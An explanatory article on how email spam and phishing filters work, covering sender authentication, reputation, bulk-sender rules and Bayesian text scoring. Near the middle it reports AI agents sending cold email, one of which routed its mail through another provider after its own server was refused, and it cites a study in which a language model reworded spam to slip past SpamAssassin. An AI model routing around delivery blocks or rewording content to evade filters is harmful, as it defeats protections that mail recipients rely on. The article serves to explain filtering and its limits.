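# AI-written email and the limits of spam and phishing filters

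## What email filters sort, and how their errors are counted

An email filter is software that decides whether the receiving mail server refuses a message, puts it in a spam folder or delivers it to the inbox. Mail providers run filters because close to half of the world's email is spam. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put the share at 44.99% in 2025. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*.

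For most of their history, filters have dealt with senders who mailed one text to many people. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, have changed that. They can classify messages, but they can also write a different, fluent one for every recipient. An agent is a language model with tools, such as web search and an email account, that takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A sender can use an agent to choose the recipients as well as write to them.

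A machine-written message is one whose wording comes wholly or mainly from a language model, even if a person pastes it into an email and sends it by hand. Automated email is mail that software sends, whoever wrote the text. A shop's receipt is automated, for example, though a person probably wrote its template. An email that an AI agent writes and sends is both machine-written and automated. The distinction matters because a filter that treated all automated email as suspect would filter out receipts, password resets and flight-change notices.

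### Kinds of unwanted mail

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Unsolicited email in bulk, fraudulent or not | Two million people receive the same advertisement for diet pills |
| Phishing | A message that poses as a trusted party to obtain a click, a password, data or money | A false bank notice asks the reader to log in and confirm an address |
| Spear phishing | Phishing written for one recipient, using facts about that person | A researcher receives a link to "the slides" from a conference where she spoke last week |
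| Business email compromise | Fraud in which a message appears to come from a colleague, executive or supplier and asks for a payment or data, often with no link or attachment | A clerk receives two lines from the "chief executive" about an invoice due today |
| Cold email | A commercial or personal approach to someone who has had no contact with the sender | A design agency offers a shop owner a new website |

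Spam and phishing overlap. Phishing sent in bulk is also spam, and Kaspersky's figure includes it. A spear-phishing message to one person is a crime in most places but is not, strictly speaking, spam.

In the strict sense, spam is unsolicited bulk email. This definition comes from Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, or databases of internet addresses and domains with a record of abuse. "Unsolicited" means that the recipient has given no verifiable permission, and "bulk" means that the message belongs to a larger collection with "substantively identical content". Spam must meet both conditions, so a sales or job enquiry to a single firm is normal email, and so is a newsletter to its subscribers. It makes no difference whether the message is an advert, a scam or a free offer. *The working definition of spam*, a page hosted by the University of Oregon, says that leaving content out of the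 definition answers the charge that blocking spam suppresses free expression. The page doesn't specify how many messages make a mailing bulk.

*The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (Spamhaus, 2003) already used the wording "substantively identical" for bulk mail, at a time when writing to many people meant sending them much the same text. This wording is harder to apply to individually written mail. If a sender has a language model write ten thousand sales pitches, each about the recipient's own work, the pitches are bulk mail in the ordinary sense but may not be "substantively identical". Spamhaus also offers a technical test, under which a message counts as spam only if the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant to it. One can argue that they are irrelevant to these pitches because the offer never changes, but the sender can plausibly argue the opposite.

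In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo reproduces a cold email from an AI agent, dated 8 September 2026. The agent criticised the market position of Kgomo's publishing tool and offered to write a memo about it. Kgomo points out that a recipient cannot tell from one tailored message how large the campaign behind it is.

Many large mail providers define spam as whatever their users complain about, according to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. This cruder definition avoids arguments with senders over permission, but it also means that a newsletter can become spam because its subscribers have forgotten signing up.

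### From the sender's server to the inbox

A phishing email from May 2026 shows how much information a filter has at each stage. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes it among the samples from a filter test by Virus Bulletin, an organisation that tests security products. The email was disguised as a purchase order, came from a business account that an attacker had probably taken over, and carried a Word document with a link to a phishing page.

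Mail servers hand messages to each other under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). This account follows *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008); the IETF, which maintains the standard, has since approved a revision. When another machine connects, the receiving server has only that machine's numerical (IP) address and the name it gives for itself, but can already refuse the session. Microsoft's guide to its filter Defender for Office 365 lists what a large provider does at this point. Defender blocks addresses and domains with a bad record and slows down any address that sends many messages in a short time. Microsoft concedes that these blocks, once critical, are now relatively easy for attackers to overcome. The purchase order came from Microsoft 365's own servers, which few organisations could realistically block.

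The envelope comes next. It consists of a return address and the recipients' addresses, and the server may refuse any of them. A long run of nonexistent recipients suggests that the sender is guessing addresses, and the server may reasonably close the connection. SMTP does not require the return address to match the "From" line the reader sees. Klensin notes that even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from somewhere else. The sender authentication checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC let the receiving server test whether a domain authorised the mail that bears its name. The purchase order passed all three because the account was genuine.

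So far the receiving server has received none of the message itself. If it allows the transfer to continue, the sending server transmits headers such as the subject, date and visible sender, then the body and any attachments. The receiving server can still refuse the message at this point, but once it replies that it has accepted the message, it must either deliver it or report that delivery failed.

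This duty makes late refusal awkward. A failure report goes to the return address, which may be forged, so an innocent stranger could receive it. Klensin's default for hostile messages is therefore to send no report. The standard also permits the server, in practice, to delete the message without telling anyone, but calls this "extremely dangerous" because people rely on mail either arriving or coming back, and advises reserving it for cases of very high confidence. A spam folder avoids both problems by keeping the message out of the way while still letting the recipient find it.

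The content gives a filter much more evidence. Defender's statistical models examine the headers, body and links, including the structure of the text and the frequency of its words. Other components scan attachments for known malware. They also open attachments and suspicious links in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. The filter also checks whether the sender mails in bulk and whom the recipient usually corresponds with, which helps it detect a near-copy of a colleague's address. The purchase-order email had a short, plain, businesslike body, and the dangerous link was inside the attached document. Microsoft's system rated the message as unlikely to be spam.

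Filters can send mail to places other than the inbox or spam folder. Microsoft quarantines suspected malware by default. Microsoft (2026) has also announced a Promotions folder in Outlook, which keeps legitimate bulk mail such as newsletters and offers out of both the main inbox and the junk folder.

Filtering continues after delivery. Defender checks a link again when the reader clicks on it, and it can remove a message from the inbox when new evidence turns up. A phishing message removed after ten minutes in an inbox can therefore count as a miss or a success, depending on the comparison. When Microsoft compares Defender with rival gateways, it counts a threat as missed if the product did not detect it before delivery. In a separate comparison, covering customers who run another vendor's filter on top of Defender, Microsoft credits its own product with 96% of the malicious mail removed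 after delivery between February and April 2026.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wanted message that the filter blocks or puts in the spam folder. A false negative is an unwanted message that the filter lets into the inbox.

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 messages, of which 450 are spam (roughly the share Kaspersky reports) and 550 are wanted. If it misses 4% of the spam and sends 2% of the wanted mail to the spam folder, the inbox receives 18 spam messages and 539 wanted ones. The spam folder receives 432 spam messages and 11 wanted ones.

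Filters commonly combine their evidence into a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Cisco, which sells a filter, gives the extreme example of a product that blocks every message, which catches 100% of spam but has a false positive rate of 100%. In Cisco's own tests, with data from 2015, rival products caught more spam than its filter in some months, but usually with a jump in false positives. The exception was June 2015, when one rival had a catch rate 0.1% better than Cisco's and the same false positive rate. The rates below are invented to show the same tradeoff for the 1,000 messages.

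| Threshold | Spam in the inbox | Wanted mail in the spam folder | Total errors | Catch rate minus five times the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 (2%) | 22 (4%) | 31 | 78 |
| Middle | 18 (4%) | 11 (2%) | 29 | 86 |
| Lenient | 45 (10%) | 1 (0.2%) | 46 | 89 |

The middle setting makes the fewest errors in total. The last column follows the formula by which Virus Bulletin ranks products, leaving aside a small adjustment for newsletters, and there the lenient setting comes first although it lets in five times as much spam as the strict one. The formula's fivefold weight on blocked wanted mail is a convention, and Răileanu and Luca stress that customers differ in the balance they want. But it is hard to dispute that blocking wanted mail is the worse error, because a reader can delete a stray advertisement in a second or two, while a job offer in the spam folder may never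 be read. Google's *So much time, so little spam* describes catching spam as relatively easy and doing so without blocking wanted mail as the challenge. The published rates for Gmail fit that priority. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder.

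The argument for leniency is weaker for fraud. One successful business email compromise can cost a firm far more than a misplaced newsletter, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the likely harm is theft. But a fraudulent payment request can look much like a real one, and real invoices are among the messages a firm most needs to receive.

Commercial filters do far better than the invented ones. In Virus Bulletin's 16-day test in May 2026, nine of eleven products caught more than 99.3% of 97,781 spam messages and blocked none of 1,177 wanted ones. The open-source filter Rspamd caught 68.0% of the spam and blocked 39 wanted messages. Its false positive rate of 3.3% lowered its final score by more than 16 points.

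Finding no false positives among 1,177 messages is only limited evidence that a filter rarely loses wanted mail. A filter that lost 0.05% of wanted mail, Somanchi's upper figure for Gmail, would pass such a test more than half the time, and one that lost 1 message in 400 would pass about one time in twenty. The spam came from three outside feeds. Such feeds mostly collect mail sent to many addresses, so they would seldom include a fraud written for one particular clerk, and the catch rates are probably poor evidence of how well the filters stop such messages.

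Providers' percentages depend on what they divide by. Google currently claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which is a share of the bad mail coming in, while Somanchi's 0.1% is a share of the inbox. In the example with 450 spam messages in 1,000, a filter that caught exactly 99.9% would leave an inbox that was about 0.08% spam. If spam rose to 900 in 1,000, the same filter would leave an inbox that was about 0.9% spam, roughly eleven times as much, even though it still caught 99.9%. By making spam easier to write, AI can therefore put more of it in inboxes through volume alone, even if no message is better at passing the filter.

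False positives are also harder to count than false negatives. According to its page, Google measures them as the share of good mail that users report as "Not spam", so a wanted message that nobody looks for isn't counted.

The checks along a message's path cover its sender, its content, and how many similar messages are being sent. Filters assess the sender from the connection, the envelope and sender authentication, and the content from the body, links and attachments. Sending volume, complaints and matches in other mailboxes help show how many similar messages there are. The purchase order came from a real business and its text was harmless, but the link inside the document, or a run of similar documents in other people's mail, could still have given it away.

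## Checking who sent the message

Sender authentication consists of three checks: the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC). All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names.

Suppose a café receives two invoices. Harbour Paper, an invented stationery supplier, sends the first from its own server, with billing@harbourpaper.example on the "From" line. A fraudster who owns the domain parcelnotes.example sends the second from a rented server, with the same "From" line but different bank details. The café's owner sees the same sender on both.

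### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

SPF dates from 2003, according to *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how domains configure it. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope's return address and looks up the list of machines that may send for that domain. It checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. Harbour Paper's server is on Harbour Paper's list, so the genuine invoice passes.

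The forgery would fail if its return address also named Harbour Paper, because the rented server is not on Harbour Paper's list. But the return address and the "From" line can name different domains. If the return address names parcelnotes.example, the receiving server checks the fraudster's list, finds the rented server there and records a pass. Herr and Levine (2026) point out in the current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that any domain owner, "even a bad actor", can obtain an SPF pass.

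Some legitimate mail also fails SPF. If the café's owner has an old address that forwards to a new one, the final server checks the forwarding machine, which Harbour Paper never listed. Mailing lists cause similar problems.

DKIM relies on a cryptographic signature instead of a list of machines. Harbour Paper's server signs each outgoing message with a private key and names the signing domain in a header. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signing domain took some responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature usually survives forwarding, unless a machine on the way alters the text. But a message can carry a valid signature from any domain, so the fraudster can sign the forgery as parcelnotes.example and pass this check too.

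DMARC deals with this gap by checking the domain in the "From" line, the address the reader sees. The receiving server looks up that domain's DMARC record, and the message passes if either SPF or DKIM passed for a matching domain. Under the default "relaxed" setting, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation's domain, so news.harbourpaper.example matches harbourpaper.example. Under the "strict" setting, they must be identical.

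| Check | What the receiving server compares | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The connecting machine with the list of the return address's domain | Pass, for harbourpaper.example | Pass, for parcelnotes.example |
| DKIM | The signature with the public key of the signing domain | Pass, for harbourpaper.example | Pass, for parcelnotes.example |
| DMARC | The domains that passed with the domain on the "From" line | Pass | Fail |

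A DMARC failure doesn't necessarily stop the forgery. In its DMARC record, Harbour Paper asks receivers to do nothing in particular with failing mail ("none"), treat it as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject"). Receivers can ignore this request, and Herr and Levine explain that some authorised messages also fail the check. If the record is set to "none", the forged invoice may well reach the café. Harbour Paper can still ask receiving servers for reports, which would show that an unknown machine is using its name.

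Many domain owners stop at this reporting stage. Valimail (2026), which sells DMARC services, put adoption at 78% but enforcement (a policy of "quarantine" or "reject") at only 42%. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* cites another report, in which 52.2% of leading domains had no DMARC record. The two reports evidently measured different sets of domains, but both found a large gap between publishing a record and asking receivers to act on it.

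The IETF moved DMARC onto its Standards Track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The basic comparison is unchanged, but the new version drops a setting that let domain owners apply their policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Under the new standard, a domain that asked receivers to reject a quarter of its failing mail is now asking them to reject all of it. Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026), a blog by a company that sells email tests, reports that as of September none of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had publicly committed to the new reading. Different receivers can therefore treat the same record differently.

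### Sender reputation

Authentication identifies the sender, and sender reputation is a score for that sender's server or domain, based on its age, its sending volume and the complaints against it. When a message passes DMARC, the receiver can safely use it to raise or lower the reputation of the domain on the "From" line. When a message fails, Herr and Levine advise that it should not affect that domain's reputation, since someone else may have sent it.

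Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputation of the IP address, the domain, the links and the wider network among the factors Yahoo considers. Yahoo says poor reputation usually sends mail to the spam folder only when combined with other faults, such as disguised links.

**Blocklists** are the simplest form of reputation. The receiving server checks whether the connecting address or a domain in the message is on a list such as Spamhaus's. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that mail from a listed address is more likely to be marked as spam. Many small firms share a sending address through a mailing service, so one customer's spam can harm the others.

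**Reverse DNS** finds the name associated with an IP address, the opposite of an ordinary DNS lookup. Google requires that name to lead back to the same address. This helps separate established mail servers from home computers and hastily rented machines, but it doesn't show whether the sender is honest. Whoever controls a block of addresses also controls its reverse records, so someone who only runs a machine within the block can't create one alone. Unspam reports that Spamhaus began phasing in a similar requirement in November 2026.

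**Age** matters because a new domain has no record of good behaviour. Fraudsters use new domains and discard them to avoid a record of bad behaviour. Darktrace (2026), a security company, counted more than 1.6 million phishing emails from newly created domains in 2025, about 5% of the 32 million it detected. Some providers also restrict new customers' outgoing mail. According to Unspam, since September 2026 an organisation in its first 31 days on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business mail service, has been limited to 10% of its normal daily quota of outside recipients.

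A sender's **volume history** gives the receiver a baseline. Google advises senders to increase their volume slowly and warns that suddenly doubling it can slow delivery or damage their reputation. Yahoo warns that a spike can make a sender look compromised. Comparing new mail with the baseline helps catch a stolen account that suddenly mails thousands of people, but not one that sends a single false invoice.

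Senders can fake some of this history. Unspam describes a blocklist called Heatwave, which the email company Validity launched in September 2026. It lists more than a million domains that had exchanged mail between controlled accounts to simulate interested readers.

A sender's **complaint rate** is the share of its messages that recipients mark as spam. The rate depends on which messages the provider counts, and Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* specifies mail delivered to the inbox. If a firm sends 5,000 messages and 1,000 reach the inbox, five complaints make a rate of 0.5% by Yahoo's method. The rate would be 0.1% if it were based on all the messages sent.

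Reputation systems also produce false positives. According to Unspam, senders with long histories and correct authentication reported that Outlook.com slowed or refused their mail for about a week in late February 2026. In some cases, they said, Outlook.com cited the reputation of their addresses. Microsoft acknowledged only that it had temporarily refused mail from certain addresses at higher rates.

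### The rules for bulk senders

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have published rules that require large senders to use parts of this system. The table combines information from the companies' own pages, including Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

| | Gmail | Yahoo Mail | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | Close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal accounts | A "significant volume"; Yahoo declines to give a number | More than 5,000 messages a day to consumer accounts |
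| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both must pass |
| DMARC | A record, and a match with SPF or DKIM | Must pass | Must pass |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% | No published figure |
| Marketing mail | One-click unsubscribe | One-click unsubscribe | Unsubscribing must be easy |
| In force since | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |

If all 5,000 of a sender's messages reach the inbox, a 0.1% complaint rate is five complaints and 0.3% is fifteen. Google counts mail from all subdomains of a primary domain together, and a domain that reaches the bulk threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. A bulk sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven days in a row.

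The main changes since 2025 concern enforcement. In November 2025, Google began refusing more non-compliant mail, either temporarily or permanently. Microsoft announced its rules in April 2025 in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) and changed the penalty before they took effect. Microsoft's pages are still inconsistent about the penalty. The policy page describes delivery to the junk folder first and refusal later, while *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes refusal. According to Unspam, the April revision dropped the junk-folder stage.

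Yahoo's 0.3% limit was still in force when Palisade checked it on 28 July 2026 for *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*. Unspam found no new numerical threshold from any of the three companies in 2026.

All three accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a bulk sender can comply fully without asking anyone to block messages that forge its domain. The rules mainly make large senders identifiable, so that complaints count against the right domain.

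Google and Yahoo still ask smaller senders for SPF or DKIM, valid reverse DNS and a complaint rate below 0.3%. But the complaint rate means little for someone who sends 20 messages a day, since a single complaint makes it 5% for that day. Google's list of penalties is addressed to bulk senders, and a mailbox that sends 40 messages a day would take about four months to send 5,000.

The rules also do not cover email sent to most workplaces. Google's do not apply to mail sent to Workspace, its service for organisations, and Microsoft's apply only to its consumer service. Whether a false invoice reaches a clerk at work therefore depends on the employer's own filter.

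### Fraud with a clean record

A DMARC pass shows that the domain in the From address authorised the message. Herr and Levine state that it is not a judgement of the message or the domain's owner, and does not guarantee that the mail is safe or wanted. The fraudster in the example can therefore get around the check by sending from another domain instead of forging Harbour Paper's.

A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the supplier's, such as harbour-paper.example. Because the fraudster owns the domain, its mail passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, though filters may treat a new domain as suspicious. The fraudster can also use a free mailbox with "Harbour Paper Accounts" as the display name. The three checks authenticate the domain, not the person using it, so mail from any customer of a large provider can pass under the provider's name. The DMARC standard explicitly excludes lookalike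 domains and misleading display names from its scope.

A false invoice is hardest to catch when the fraudster breaks into Harbour Paper's real mailbox and sends it from there. The email then has the company's authentication and years of ordinary mail behind it, and it may continue an existing conversation with the café. The purchase order in Virus Bulletin's test probably came from such an account. Darktrace's *Out of Character* describes similar phishing emails from suppliers' accounts, some of them familiar to the recipients. All of the emails passed SPF, and some also passed DKIM and DMARC. Their subject lines were dull, for example a new "approved statement", and Microsoft's filter did not rate any of them as spam.

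Unwanted mail can also come from a legitimate account. A person who uses a language model to write a few dozen sales pitches a day, or lets an agent send them from the same mailbox, starts with that mailbox's existing reputation. Unspam notes that no mailbox provider had published a rule aimed specifically at cold email. In November 2025, M3AAWG, an industry body that works against messaging abuse, condemned cold emailers who evade volume limits or hide behind other domains, but it cannot enforce that position.

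### How much phishing passes

Darktrace found that 70% of the phishing emails it detected in 2025 passed DMARC. The company's earlier figure, in BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks* (2024), was lower. Both figures come from the vendor and count only what its own product caught, so they leave out the phishing it missed and probably much of what other servers had already refused.

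That selection makes the increase difficult to interpret. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 phishing emails, of which 620 pass DMARC and 380 fail. If mail servers reject 114 of the failures, 886 emails remain, and the share that passes rises from 62% to 70% because DMARC blocked more mail. The share could also have risen because fraudsters moved to authenticated accounts, and the published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

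Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, analyzed 450 million emails and found that 43% failed SPF, more than 44% had no valid DKIM signature and 46% failed DMARC, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. The 46% doesn't measure how much phishing DMARC stops, because badly configured legitimate mail also fails these checks and a failure doesn't mean that the receiver blocked the message.

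The strongest claim for DMARC comes from the same vendor report that counted missing records. According to BetaNews, the share of phishing emails that receivers accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%, which the vendor attributes to strict DMARC mandates. DMARC can only stop mail that fails it, so if roughly 70% of phishing passes, DMARC alone could not cut the acceptance rate for all phishing to 14.2%. The figure makes more sense if it mainly covers messages that forged a protected domain, where DMARC should work well.

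None of these studies separately measures how much unwanted mail the sender checks stop. The web host Hostinger found that 44% of mail to its customers reached the inbox in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Email is at an inflection point*, but that figure reflects every stage of filtering. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a large share of the phishing left for later filters arrives with valid authentication.

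### Two agents try to send mail

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) published two emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. He did not test the senders' claims about their mail.

The first agent called itself an instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, could not borrow its operator's identity, and had set up its own mail server. Other servers accepted six of its seven messages. The server for the seventh refused the connection because the agent's machine had no reverse DNS, which the agent could not fix because it did not control the block of addresses the machine was in. It said Google and Proton had accepted its mail while a stricter small host had not, and concluded that its success depended entirely on the leniency of large providers.

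The second agent wrote about website sign-up forms with hidden traps for AI applicants. According to a delivery note, the email was sent through another provider because the agent's own server could not deliver to most mail providers.

One detail of the first account is plausible, though it looks odd at first. Google requires reverse DNS from every sender, but it directs its penalties mainly at bulk senders, and seven messages are far below bulk volume. Seven messages are also far too few to estimate a success rate. A server that accepts a message may still put it in the spam folder, where the agent couldn't see it.

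The agents may have had different results because the addresses they rented had different histories. The second agent solved its problem by sending through a provider whose mail other servers already accepted. An agent with access to its user's mailbox has that advantage from the start.

### Why better writing does not help a forger

These checks have an advantage over filters that read the text because they do not depend on wording. If a language model rewrites the forged Harbour Paper invoice in perfect English, the rented server is still missing from Harbour Paper's SPF list, the signature still belongs to parcelnotes.example, and the message still fails DMARC. Similarly, if a new domain sends ten thousand invoices, wording each one differently does not hide the volume or the domain's lack of history. AI-written text alone therefore does not help forged mail or crude bulk mail pass these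 checks.

Complaint rates are a partial exception, because they depend on how readers react. Someone who believes a sales pitch was written personally may ignore it or decline instead of marking it as spam. If enough recipients do that, better writing will protect the sender's reputation, even though no filter has analyzed the text.

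## Scoring the text of a message

A message that passes the sender checks goes on to the text filter, the part of a mail filter that scores words and structure. Large providers reveal little about their text filters. The Apache Software Foundation publishes the rules and scores for its free filter, SpamAssassin, which makes it easier to study.

### Rules, points and a threshold

SpamAssassin runs hundreds of tests on each message. Each test looks for one feature, such as a stock phrase or a subject line in capitals, and has a point value. The filter adds up the points for the tests that match and classifies the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default.

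These examples come from a 2024 copy of SpamAssassin's score file and apply to an installation that uses every kind of test.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Promise of a 100% guarantee | 2.699 |
| "Dear Friend" greeting | 2.577 |
| Money-back promise | 1.232 |
| No reverse DNS for the sending machine | 0.793 |
| Subject line in capitals | 0.5 |
| SPF pass | −0.001 |

A message that opens with "Dear Friend" and promises a 100% guarantee gets 5.3 points, which is enough to mark it as spam, though neither phrase is enough alone. An SPF pass takes off only a thousandth of a point. According to a comment in the file, a larger reward would probably lead more spammers to set up SPF.

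A perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, sets most of the points. According to SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, it searches for values that keep both false positives and false negatives low. The developers aim for about one false positive in 2,500 wanted messages at the default threshold. They still describe that threshold, 5.0, as "quite aggressive" and advise internet providers to use something like 8 or 10.

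The right points also depend on who receives the mail. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* advises medical organisations to lower the points for drug names, and mortgage brokers to lower them for talk of debt. The same guide works through a spam email that an early version of the filter missed. The email got 0.65 points for "!!!" in the subject, 0.32 for having no plain-text version and 0.3 for its formatting. Its total of 1.3 was far below that installation's threshold of 9, and well below the default.

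Rules for particular phrases go out of date. The 2024 file gives zero points to the tests for mortgage refinancing and "strong buy" share tips, which switches them off. Spammers can also read the rules, install the filter and test a message on it before sending.

### Letting the mail set the points

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter that identifies signs of spam from example messages. He had spent six months writing rules by hand. A test for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more wanted mail. So he had a program count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. It found signs of spam that he would probably not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic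 term.

Graham's method is a form of naive Bayes, and its mathematics is short. Let b(w) be the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and g(w) the share of wanted messages that contain it. Their ratio, b(w) / g(w), is the likelihood ratio of the word. Bayes' rule says how the word changes the odds that a message is spam:

odds after = odds before × b(w) / g(w)

Suppose "click" appears in 24% of spam and 3% of wanted mail, so its likelihood ratio is 8. If the odds that a message is spam were even before the filter counted the word, they are now 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

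With several words, the filter multiplies by each ratio in turn:

odds after = odds before × b(w₁) / g(w₁) × … × b(wₙ) / g(wₙ)

This step assumes that the words occur independently of each other within spam, and also within wanted mail. The assumption is what makes the method "naive". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(b(w₁) / g(w₁)) + … + log(b(wₙ) / g(wₙ))

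The result is again a list of points, a total and a threshold, but now the points come from the mail. Words that are more common in wanted mail have negative logarithms, so they count in a message's favour. The total has a definite meaning, because anyone can convert log-odds back into a probability. Graham complained that nobody, including SpamAssassin's developers, knew what its "score" meant.

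Graham wrote the same calculation in terms of a spam probability for each word, p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w)). The two forms agree because p(w) / (1 − p(w)) equals b(w) / g(w). He then made some adjustments by trial and error:

- He doubled the counts from wanted mail, to reduce false positives.
- He kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words the filter had never seen 0.4.
- He used only the fifteen words furthest from 0.5, and treated a message as spam if the combined probability was above 0.9.

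One of his examples only just crossed that threshold, with a combined probability of 0.9027. "Madam" and "promotion" each had a probability of 0.99, but "shortest" and "mandatory" were each below 0.05.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives. He is a programmer, and he trained and tested the filter only on his own mail. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp, and no spam mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. One of the few spam messages that got through happened to contain the names of several programming languages and one of his friends.

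### Rare words and words that travel together

Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of each other, which is false. As Robinson points out in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, emails that contain "sex" are more likely to contain "porn". If two words always appear together and each has a likelihood ratio of 8, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 64, although the second word adds no information. The filter can still classify the message correctly, but its estimated probability will be much too extreme.

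Rare words cause a different problem. If a word has appeared in one message and that message was spam, the simple formula gives it a spam probability of 1. Robinson replaced p(w) with a weighted average:

f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of messages that contain the word, x is the probability assumed for an unknown word, and s is the weight of that assumption. With Robinson's suggested starting values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen only in spam gets 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after nine, instead of 1.

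Robinson also changed how the filter combines the words. For n words, his method multiplies the values of f(w), takes −2 times the natural logarithm of the product, and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This gives H, which is close to 0 when the message has many words typical of wanted mail. Repeating the calculation with 1 − f(w) gives S, which is close to 0 when the message has many words typical of spam. The final score is (1 + H − S) / 2, which is near 1 for spam and near 0 for wanted mail.

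The advantage shows when someone forwards a spam message to a friend to discuss it. The email contains strong evidence both for and against being spam, so H and S are both near 0 and the score is near 0.5. Naive Bayes may be almost certain that the same email is spam. In tests, Robinson's method agreed with how people had sorted mail more consistently than naive Bayes did. Robinson did not know whether its handling of related words was the reason.

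SpamAssassin still has a statistical component built on Graham's and Robinson's work. In the 2024 file, its result adds between −1.9 and 3.7 points to the total from all the tests, so even a near-certain spam result based on the words can't reach the default threshold unless another test also adds points.

### One offer in two wordings

Suppose a design agency sends a shop owner a cold email about a trial website. In the stock version, the agency calls the website "free" and "guaranteed" and tells the owner to "hurry" and "click" for the "offer". In the plain version, the agency says the trial has no "cost", asks whether the shop would like more "orders" and suggests a "call" on "Tuesday".

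All the figures in the table are invented. The filter starts from even odds. Points are base-2 logarithms, so each point doubles the odds of spam and each minus point halves them. Graham's threshold is a spam probability of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1, or about 3.2 points. Words missing from the table are equally common in spam and wanted mail, so they add no points.

| Word | Per 1,000 spam messages | Per 1,000 wanted messages | Likelihood ratio | Stock version | Plain version |
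|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| website | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guaranteed | 80 | 5 | 16 | +4 | |
| click | 240 | 30 | 8 | +3 | |
| hurry | 32 | 4 | 8 | +3 | |
| free | 160 | 40 | 4 | +2 | |
| offer | 160 | 40 | 4 | +2 | |
| cost | 60 | 30 | 2 | | +1 |
| orders | 60 | 30 | 2 | | +1 |
| call | 50 | 100 | 1/2 | | −1 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 80 | 1/8 | | −3 |
| **Total** | | | | **+14** | **−2** |
| **Probability of spam** | | | | **99.99%** | **20%** |

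The stock version is far over the threshold and the plain version is well under it, though the agency is selling the same thing in both. Most of the difference comes from the five sales words. Removing them lowers the total from 14 to 0, which is already low enough to pass, and adding the four business words lowers it by only another 2. Adding those four words to the stock version without removing the sales words would have left the total at 12.

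The five sales words often appear together, so the real odds for the stock version would be lower than the 16,384 to 1 that the sum implies, but the verdict would probably be the same.

Now suppose both versions link to the agency's website, and that its domain name has appeared in spam 64 times as often as in wanted mail. This adds 6 points to each. The stock version now has 20 points and the plain one has 4, so the filter catches both. In 2002, Graham expected that filters would force spammers to cut their messages to a bland sentence and a link, and that the verdict would then depend on the link. His filter checked the headers as well as the body, and he guessed that spammers would find it harder to make the headers look innocent than to change the message.

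In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used a language model to reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught. The filter then passed 73.7% of the reworded messages when most headers were removed, but only 9.4% when the original headers were kept.

### Fingerprints of copied messages

A filter can also recognise bulk mail without judging the words, by checking whether many other people have received the same message. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) has done this since the winter of 2000–2001. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, the receiving mail system calculates checksums, which are short numbers that serve as fingerprints of the text, and sends them to a DCC server. The server adds the report to its count and replies with the total number of recipients so far.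 If the total is above a limit the receiving system has chosen, the message is bulk mail.

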